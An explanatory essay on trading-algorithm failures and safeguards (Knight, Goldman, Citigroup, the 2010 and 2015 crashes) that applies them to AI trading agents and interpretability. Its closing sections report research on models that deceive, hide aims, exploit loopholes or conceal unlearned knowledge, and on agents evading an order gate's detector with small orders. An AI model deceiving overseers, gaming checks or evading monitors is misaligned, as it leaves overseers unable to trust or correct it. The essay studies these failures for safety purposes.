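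Brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail only in 2020, ten years after the flash crash, and its cost and privacy risks remain controversial. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for sharing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

With this database, investigators could reconstruct the share trading of 6 May 2010 much faster. It doesn't include futures, so they would still have to combine it with separate records for the E-mini, where the crash began. It also doesn't show why a firm placed each order, so they would still have to look for the reason in the firm's code, settings and logs.

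### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for making automated decisions accountable. They focused mainly on decisions about individuals, such as who wins a visa lottery or whose taxes the government audits.

They argued that disclosing code is insufficient because code is hard to analyse, its effects depend on its inputs and surroundings, and outsiders cannot be sure that the code they receive is the code that produced a decision. The trading cases support all three reasons. Balancer's auditors could not tell whether a rounding error mattered, the effect of the 2010 selling rule depended on who else was trading, and Knight's own engineers were wrong about what one server was running.

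Kroll and colleagues used cryptography to show that disclosure is unnecessary. Before it makes any decisions, an organisation can publish a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its program. Nobody can work out the program from the commitment, and the organisation cannot later swap in a different program without detection. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that the committed program produced a particular decision. The organisation can therefore prove that it applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret.

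A commitment to the new version of its code could have helped Knight, since the code on its eighth server could not have matched it. The FCA's review supports the claim that regulators can learn useful things without access to code.

The claim is weaker when investigators do not yet know what went wrong. A proof can confirm only what somebody has thought to check, and the SEC had no reason to check Knight's moved counter until it had traced the changes to the code. A cryptographic proof could have confirmed that the selling program of 2010 followed its rule, but that would not have explained the crash.

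## Limits and halts that work without understanding the code

A limit on what a program may send to the market works even if the program's own rules are wrong. A firm that blocks every order above $10 million doesn't need to know whether a bug, a typing mistake or a bad strategy produced the order.

### The Market Access Rule

Most traders reach a US exchange through a broker. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks, an arrangement known as naked access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

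The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) took effect in 2011. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct control of these checks, so a customer whose program is malfunctioning cannot switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

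The check must run automatically before the order reaches the exchange. It must also count orders sent, although one commenter had asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades. For example, a program with a $10 million limit might send fifty orders of $1 million each before the first trade report comes back. A check that counts only completed trades would let all fifty through, while one that counts orders would block the eleventh.

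Many strategies cancel most of their orders, so the SEC allowed brokers to count an order at less than its full value, based on how often such orders lead to trades. This is reasonable, but a discount calculated on quiet days may be far too large on a day when most of the orders are filled.

Brokers choose the exact numbers themselves, and firms and exchanges also use other controls:

| Control | What it measures | Where it sits | What it blocks |
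|---|---|---|---|
| Capital limit | Total value of positions and open orders | At the broker, before the exchange | Any order that would exceed the total |
| Price and size check | One order, or a short run of orders | At the broker, before the exchange | Orders with an implausible price or size |
| Message-rate block | Messages sent per second | In the firm's order router | Further messages |
| Kill switch | Nothing by itself; a person or another check triggers it | At the trading firm | All new orders, and it cancels open ones |
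| Price band | The current price against a recent average | Across all US share exchanges | Trades outside the band, and sometimes all trading for five minutes |

Where a broker applies a limit affects how well it works. If a broker wants to hold a customer to $1 million across five exchanges and checks orders separately at each one, it has to set five limits of $200,000. A customer who uses only one exchange can then trade only $200,000. A single check that all orders pass through avoids this problem, but it has to be fast.

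### Knight's $2 million limit

Knight Capital's unwanted shares collected in its 33 Account. If that account's $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it could have stopped the accident almost at once. The limit counted shares owned and shares sold short together, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). At an even pace over the 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the account would have reached it in less than a second:

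- Total position: $3.5 billion bought + $3.15 billion sold short = $6.65 billion
- Pace: $6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = $2.46 million a second
- Time to reach the limit: $2 million / $2.46 million a second = 0.8 seconds

This assumes that Knight traded at an even pace, that the account was empty when the market opened, that all the unwanted shares went into it, and that the block would have worked instantly. The first assumption is the least realistic, since trading was heavier later in the morning. But if Knight had started at a hundredth of its average pace, the account would still have reached the limit in 81 seconds.

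Knight lost $460 million, about 7% of the value of these positions. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. A few more orders might have been filled after the block, but the loss would still have been a tiny fraction of what Knight lost.

A $2 million block might have been impractical for a firm of Knight's size, because the 33 Account also held other positions and an automatic stop could have interrupted legitimate business on ordinary days. But the exact number matters little, since Knight would have reached even a $200 million limit in 81 seconds at the average pace, after losing roughly $14 million.

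The SEC also suggested a control that would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 100 shares and the router has already bought 100, the next buy order is wrong. The engineer who writes this check must know what the router is for, but doesn't need to know about Power Peg, the old function that caused the accident.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it did not certify actual compliance.

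### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

A year after Knight's accident, Goldman Sachs did have automatic blocks in place when a program sent mistaken orders. One of Goldman's systems tried to match customers' orders for share options with the firm's own conditional offers to trade, which were supposed to stay inside the firm unless the system found a match. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error in new software turned these offers into live orders on 20 August 2013 and priced them all at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

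Goldman's systems had a message-rate block that stopped outgoing orders when too many were sent too quickly. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, the block worked several times that morning, but staff repeatedly lifted it before the market opened and during the first two minutes of trading. The employee responsible believed he had the authority to lift it, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

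Goldman also checked prices, but it allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during regular trading. The SEC found that the regular range would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

Within minutes of the opening, other traders had filled orders for 1.5 million option contracts. Goldman lost $38 million, but The Star reports that it could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Exchange rules allow this for trades that are clearly mistakes. Knight's trades were mostly at plausible prices, so a similar rule would have been less likely to save it.

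The SEC also found a weakness that had not contributed to the incident. Goldman calculated its capital usage only every 30 minutes, and nothing would have automatically stopped its orders if the total had been too high. At Knight's average pace, a faulty program could have built up $4.4 billion of positions between two calculations.

### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup in London, traders could dismiss some automatic checks but not others. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a deal with a client. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, divided among 349 orders for different shares.

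The trader did check the total, but a data feed was unavailable and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field the trader looked at therefore displayed −58,000,000, which seemed right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields displayed the true value.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which the trader could not override, but most were for soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once and did. A final window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

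| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended some after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

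Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket, 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks automatically stopped more than half of the basket. They let the rest through because they checked each order separately and stopped only those above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have been worth almost $700 billion without triggering the value limit.

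Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but nobody had added it to the London version of the software. Another limit, on an order's size relative to a share's usual daily trading, applied to orders that went directly to the market but not to those that went through Citigroup's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either limit would have stopped all the orders.

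The execution algorithm worked as intended, so someone who read its code would probably have found nothing to correct. It spread each order over the rest of the day, which is why Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion in 14 minutes. A reader of the order-entry code might have objected to using −1 as a price, but a basket limit would have stopped this order even if nobody had noticed that flaw.

One of the controls that operated during trading suspended orders when a share's price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

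People were supposed to be monitoring too. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it was answering clients' questions about the falling market. Its staff telephoned other desks and checked the news for an explanation, but did not answer 284 alerts about the basket. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had noticed the mistake when a different screen showed a large negative position instead of the expected positive one.

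Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London and cut the limit on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million. These repairs were evidently not difficult, and the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators together fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

The new basket limit is still almost seventy times what the trader meant to sell. A trader who typed ten times the intended amount would not have reached it, although the other limits might have stopped some of the orders. Hard limits are good at preventing disasters, but they can let through smaller mistakes that are still expensive.

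At both Goldman and Citigroup, automatic checks caught many of the bad orders in time, but people then overrode some of those checks. Firms allow overrides because unusually large orders are sometimes genuine. It might be safer to require a second person's approval, preferably from someone who did not enter the order and has time to examine it.

### A limit that stopped half a trade

Blocks that nobody can override can also cause losses. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling that number at the day's closing price. The Prudential Regulation Authority explains that the exchange rejected both orders because it did not accept single orders above €20 million.

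Staff at Citigroup saw that the exchange had rejected the buy order. They split it in two, and an order for 2 million shares reached the closing auction in time. They noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sell order. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares at any available price and sold none, which pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

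The exchange's limit worked correctly, but it applied to each order separately, and the two orders were safe only as a pair. Citigroup's monitoring software did not link related orders either. People can set automatic limits without understanding the program that sends the orders, but they still need to understand the trades.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

US exchanges responded to the flash crash of 2010 by pausing trading in individual shares after large price moves, starting that June. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which also prevents trades outside a moving price band, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

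The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 5% above and below that average for most large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones. In the LULD Plan's example, a large company's share with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues normally if, before it ends, buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers cancel them. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

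A 5% band would have blocked the one-cent trades in Accenture's shares in 2010, whatever had caused the orders.

The new system had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after bad news from China. Exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange, were the worst affected. Market makers normally value these funds from the prices of the shares the funds hold. But nearly half of those shares did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening, partly because of safeguards against extreme moves, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

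The price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Those products averaged more than three halts each, so for many of them a five-minute pause was not enough to restore orderly trading.

One reason was the way trading restarted. NYSE Arca, the exchange where many of the funds were listed, held an auction after each halt but accepted only prices within a set range of the last one. This rule was meant to prevent absurd prices, but it could also prolong them. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share, its price has dropped to $70, and each auction can raise the price by at most a hypothetical 10%. The first auction cannot go above $77, and the next three are limited to $84.70, $93.17 and $102.49. If the price could rise only in auctions, it would take four of them, and at least 20 minutes, to get back to $100.

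Market makers could have bought the cheap funds in these auctions, but many stayed away. Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that their absence had kept the cycle of halts going, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. They had some reason to be cautious, because they could not easily offset the purchase of a fund while many of the shares it held were not trading.

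SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses followed a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that tracked the S&P 500 most closely were more likely to pause, while funds that usually traded a lot relative to their size were less likely to. Neither a fund's size nor the usual depth of its order book helped predict a pause.

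These results explain why the halts started but do not show whether they made things worse overall. Without the halts, some investors might have sold at even lower prices. ICI, which represents fund companies, argued that the price bands had worked and blamed the exchanges for using different rules to restart trading. ICI had an interest in defending the design of the funds, but its explanation fits the repeated halts well. The five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010 was simpler because it stopped one contract on one exchange. In 2015, hundreds of funds and shares stopped and restarted at different times, even though traders needed the prices of some to value the others.

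### Safeguards that many firms use at once

Firms' own safeguards can interact in a similar way. Min and Borch found that the trading firms they interviewed generally had kill switches and routinely used them when losses became excessive. Each firm protects itself by leaving the market, but the firms that remain then have fewer others to trade with.

During the 2010 flash crash, many firms' programs stopped because of a check on their data. These firms receive prices directly from each exchange and compare them with a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. If the two disagree, the program may be trading on wrong prices, so stopping is sensible. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by an average of only 0.008 seconds, but its public data for some shares were more than 20 seconds late. The feeds therefore disagreed, and programs stopped trading when the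 market most needed buyers.

The SEC and the CFTC did not consider these withdrawals a dominant cause of the crash. Min and Borch side with researchers who consider them more important. They suggest that the same problem could arise with other precautions, including stop-loss orders and limits on a firm's losses. They base this argument mainly on official documents and other people's research about 2010, and much less on their 189 interviews and fieldwork. It is therefore a plausible explanation of how safeguards can make a fall worse, but it does not measure how often they do.

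Regulators could require market makers to stay in difficult markets. Min and Borch note that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. The agreement for CME's Amsterdam market also excused them during extreme volatility. A stricter duty could keep more buyers in a falling market, but it would conflict with the advice to switch off a program as soon as it seems to be malfunctioning. Regulators would need an exception for genuine faults, and firms would be tempted to use it whenever trading became unprofitable.

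### Tyler Capital's procedures

Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 employees, had used only machine-learned strategies since 2014. It relied on safeguards that did not depend on reading trading rules. In 2017, the firm switched off its system after a ship cut its monitoring cables.

The firm's staff had written a procedure for incidents, which an alert set in motion. The head of trading took charge and worked with the firm's engineers, its network supplier and the exchange. The firm's machine-learning experts did not lead the response. When the connection came back about twelve hours later, staff checked the system, compared all their order records and kept a backup connection running for another twelve hours. They then reviewed their response.

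In 2018 Tyler also hired an American law firm to help it simulate a crisis. Staff designed a scenario in which several of the system's strategies combined to build huge positions and cause a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working. They had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make this possible. The lawyers then questioned them as a regulator might, and called Tyler's protections "extremely strong". Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards. Min and Borch had access to confidential documents about the exercise, but Tyler was paying the firm that gave the favourable assessment.

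Tyler shut down a system that was apparently working well, only because staff could no longer watch it closely. By contrast, Knight's engineers in 2012 could read every line of their router's code but had no written guidance on when to disconnect it. They kept it running for 45 minutes while a huge unwanted position grew on their screens.

The comparison is unfair to Knight in some ways. Knight was handling customers' orders, so switching off its router would have let down its clients, while Tyler traded only its owners' money and could stop at any time. Tyler's staff also faced a much easier problem, because nothing was wrong with their trading. Still, they took almost half an hour to respond, which would have been far too slow if the system had been losing money as fast as Knight's. Min and Borch think a real trading fault would probably have prompted a faster response, but they conclude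 that firms need automatic safeguards as well as good procedures.

One firm's experience does not show that firms with such procedures have fewer accidents. Min and Borch studied people at 141 institutions and thought Tyler had probably done more than most to prepare for failures. They checked employees' accounts against documents and their own observations, but Tyler had agreed to be named and hoped to set an example for the industry. Researchers would need incident records from many firms, including some that had prepared less carefully, to find out whether Tyler's procedures prevent losses.

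## What the trading record implies about interpretability for AI agents

Tyler Capital switched off a system whose trading rules nobody had written, while Knight Capital kept running one that its engineers could read line by line. Cases like these suggest an argument about AI agents:

1. Rule-based trading code is about as readable as a working system can be.
2. Firms that used it still had serious failures, because of how they installed it, what data it received, how it interacted with other programs and how fast it acted.
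3. AI agents face the same kinds of failure.
4. Interpretability alone, however good it becomes, will therefore not prevent those failures in AI agents.

This narrow conclusion leaves open how useful interpretability is. But if it is right, a company that understood its model perfectly would still need to check which version was running, limit what the model could do and find out who else was using it.

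### How readable models were by late 2026

Source code sets a high standard for interpretability because it completely specifies what the computer does. An explanation of a neural network is a summary that somebody has to check against what the network does.

A neural network computes with neurons, small units that each turn many numbers into one. For years most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of the original neurons.

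*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread this evidence. They had found almost no neurons that made sense in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer make sense. For language models, Cammarata puts the share of neurons with one main job at about 90%, counting positive and negative activations separately, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

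Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

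Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how few neurons one open model needs. For each token, a word or part of a word, they kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so there is still much more to read in the larger models.

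An average error of 2.9% may also hide large errors in rare situations, which is where failures tend to happen. Balancer's rounding error, for example, was negligible for large amounts but ruinous for tiny ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that outsiders don't know whether these results apply to the leading companies' unpublished models.

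Even if Cammarata is entirely right, a network whose neurons each have one clear job is like a program whose lines each make sense. After an engineer moved the counter in Knight's router, every line made sense on its own, but the order in which the lines ran made the program dangerous. So rule-based code still seems a fair upper limit on how readable a model is likely to become soon.

### Old failures in new agents

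The trading record only partly supports the second step. Balancer and AXA Rosenberg lost money because of faults in the code itself, which a better reader could have caught. The argument is about the other failures, and it holds only if AI agents are prone to them too.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading agents that run on language models. Two experts rated each design's security and how well it would anticipate a market shock, react to it, limit losses and recover. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

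Seven of the designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. The code also differs from the papers, so anyone who relied on the papers would be wrong about what they were running, as Knight was about its eighth server. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released program contains neither. FinMem's cautious mode is in the code, but the program never uses it.

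All seven are research prototypes that cannot send an order to a broker, and a firm that connected one to a real account might add its own limits. The ratings also involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same papers, it disagreed with the experts on 53% of the individual ratings. The finding that limits are missing is more solid, because anyone can check the code for limits.

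An agent's behaviour can also change when a supplier upgrades the model it runs on. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine this happening to a hedge fund's trading strategy. The fund's results could change without setting off any alert, because no single part is broken. Knight could have compared the files on its own servers, but a fund that uses a model over the internet usually has no file to compare.

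### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena also measured how language models trade when bad news arrives or prices fall. They showed each of 108 market snapshots three times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Every snapshot included a holding of 300 shares and recent prices. Half also included a single unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without news, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought.

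Wang and Saxena also tested the models on real hoaxes, including a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. Gemini sold in response to that tweet in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. It had apparently recalled the event instead of judging the claim. A tester who used only the original tweet would have overestimated Gemini's caution, but could have found the mistake by changing one name, without looking inside the model.

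Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for one asset worth $100, with up to 800 agents. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and bought or sold as often as one of the real models had. Other simulated traders, who knew the true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price was too low. If somebody sells at a steady pace, the price should stop falling when these traders buy just as fast:

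fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

This formula can be compared with the simulated results:

| Seller | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Fall by the formula | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Larger program, like the one in 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the fake report | about 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

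The agents sold slightly fewer shares than the smaller program but did far more damage, mainly because they sold faster. They also did more damage than the formula predicts, probably in part because each agent sold all its shares in a single order. With single orders, 200 agents caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5%, in about nine runs out of ten. When they split their sales into four orders, they no longer did.

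Agents could also deepen a crash they had not started. The larger program lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. The fall was 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. It was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna agents made no difference, because Luna did not trade on prices alone.

Someone who understood DeepSeek's internals perfectly could presumably have predicted that it would sell in a falling market. Wang and Saxena found this out with 324 questions. But neither method shows how many other agents will do the same, and the outcome depends on that number, as with the percent-of-volume programs in the BIS example. After the fake report, 100 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 2% of runs, and 300 did so in every run.

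AI agents may in one way be easier to understand as a group than the trading programs of 2010. Each firm then had its own private code, whereas thousands of agents may run on the same few models. Twelve of the 15 papers reported using models from the GPT-4 family. A regulator who understood the main models well could predict the reactions of many agents. But sharing models also makes the agents more likely to all sell at once.

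### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that do not require anyone to understand the model. A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The third control makes agents ignore news until a second source confirms it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls were:

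| Controls | Fake report | Selling program | Larger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

What a limit does when an agent reaches it matters a great deal. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% limit with a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares instead of stopping it, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, much as Min and Borch had warned.

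The price bands that US exchanges use never triggered a pause after the fake report in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold slowly enough that the five-minute average price used to set the bands fell along with the market price.

When a faster model let 400 DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes, the larger program's crash deepened to 35.9%. The fast halt and hard limits brought it back to 9.2%.

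These results come from a simulation in which the traders who knew the true value never left the market. In the real crashes of 2010 and 2015, many buyers withdrew, partly because of halts and other safeguards. A halt is much less likely to cause harm when buyers always stay. In quiet markets, the fast halt also stopped 400 Gemini agents unnecessarily 2.4 times an hour.

The simulation may exaggerate the danger in another way, because its agents all made decisions on the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs after the fake report, but 600 agents did so in 97%. The simulated stock was also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026,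 though those 1,500 would all have to trade the same stock using the same model.

### What an order gate can and cannot show

Firms can also check an agent's individual orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, through 1,680 sessions in a simulated market. The models had legitimate tasks, such as buying shares cheaply or acting as a market maker. In some sessions a gate checked every order before it reached the market. A separate detector searched the record for suspicious patterns.

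Every alert occurred because an agent's new order matched one it had placed earlier, so the agent traded with itself. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number to 2 of 30, and the gate reduced it to zero.

The gate also cut the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. It rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders, but only 16 would have traded against the agent's own orders. Another 63 broke a limit on how many different prices an agent could quote at once. Most of the reduction therefore came from that limit, which was unrelated to the alerts.

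Nandi and colleagues stress that zero alerts did not prove the agents were following the rules, because the gate blocked exactly what had set off the detector. Their search programs found schedules of small orders that escaped the detector's rules. A gate that checks orders one at a time may likewise reject an order for 60 units and then accept six orders for 10 each, much as Citigroup's limits accepted hundreds of orders that were each small enough. In one test, a detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 evasive sessions, but it also flagged 15% of an honest market maker's sessions.

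None of these rules involves estimating what an agent was trying to do. Prosecutors showed Michael Coscia's intentions partly through his instructions to a programmer, but nobody writes such instructions for each behaviour of a trained model. After a suspicious trade by an AI agent, investigators will have the agent's instructions and logs, but no hand-written rules that show what somebody intended. Readable code helped most clearly with explaining failures afterwards, so on this point the trading record supports the case for interpretability.

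### A register of agents

Limits and gates act on one agent or one account at a time. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, argue that regulators also need to know which systems operate in the same place. One of their examples is from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used programs to set the price of the same book. One program charged 0.9963 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each daily round multiplied the price by

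0.9963 × 1.270589 = 1.2659

The price rose by about 27% a day until it reached $23.7 million. Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted the rise with one multiplication, but the sellers each knew only their own rule.

Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important automated systems, with a description of each and the name of whoever controls it. They also propose licensing developers and requiring automatic shut-offs for systems that suddenly act much faster or on a much larger scale than usual. They call their work an early concept paper, and they accept that companies would object to revealing trade secrets.

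Chiodo and Müller support the plan with a calculation. *N* systems form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of *N*. If regulators deal with 70% of the systems, about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the pairs consist of two systems that they have not dealt with. Chiodo and Müller conclude that the other 91% of the interactions would be under control.

Chiodo and Müller's method works for the two booksellers, because either could have ended the spiral by switching off one program, but it does not work for a large group. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, three-quarters of 800 agents correctly ignored the fake report because no second source had confirmed it. By Chiodo and Müller's method, this should have dealt with about 94% of the pairs of agents. The other 200 agents still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs.

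A register for AI traders would be more useful if it included the total number of agents using each model and the total number of shares they hold. Grossman's 1987 proposal to publish investors' planned sales had the same purpose. The totals would reveal little about any one firm's strategy, but they would change constantly. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, suggest that regulators run their own AI agents to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for dangerous patterns across the market.

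In June 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions that covered herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. Requiring firms to report which models their agents use would help answer those questions, and it would not depend on progress in interpretability.

### Aims that nobody wrote

A trained model might learn to deceive its developers without anyone intending it, and interpretability researchers hope to detect this by looking inside the model. The trading cases provide no evidence on whether they will succeed, because none involved an algorithm that had learned to deceive. Knight's Power Peg had no aims to hide. In the cases where something was hidden, traders and managers hid it, and investigators found them out through e-mails, testimony and records.

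In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers grow AI models more than they build them, so a model can acquire tendencies that nobody chose. Questioning a model is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model could lie. Amodei wants a test, like a medical scan, that would reveal deception, power-seeking and other problems before a model's release. He thinks such a test is likely within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful AI will arrive sooner.

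Amodei expects developers to use the scan together with other methods, so the argument from trading does not refute him. It is more relevant to his example of high-stakes financial work, where he writes that companies sometimes avoid using AI because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and that interpretability could help. Trading firms have long set limits on programs from the outside, and a limit on order size works equally well on a model that nobody understands. But it would not stop a model from giving dishonest advice, because there is no simple number to check.

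Some evidence suggests that looking inside a model can expose hidden aims. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools, though Amodei does not claim the tools were essential.

Shone and Dunlap studied models that other people had retrained to behave badly in particular ways. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is more informative than the file comparison that Knight needed, because it helps to show what has changed as well as that something has. But it requires a copy of the model from before the change.

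Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had trained them to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a person who only asked the models questions might have thought it was gone. Knight's staff made a comparable mistake about Power Peg, which they had stopped using but not deleted.

These examples are encouraging, but in each of them people had introduced the problem, and the auditors had reason to think that there was one to find. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden aims. Suppose that one model in ten has one, and that an inspection finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is still

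(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

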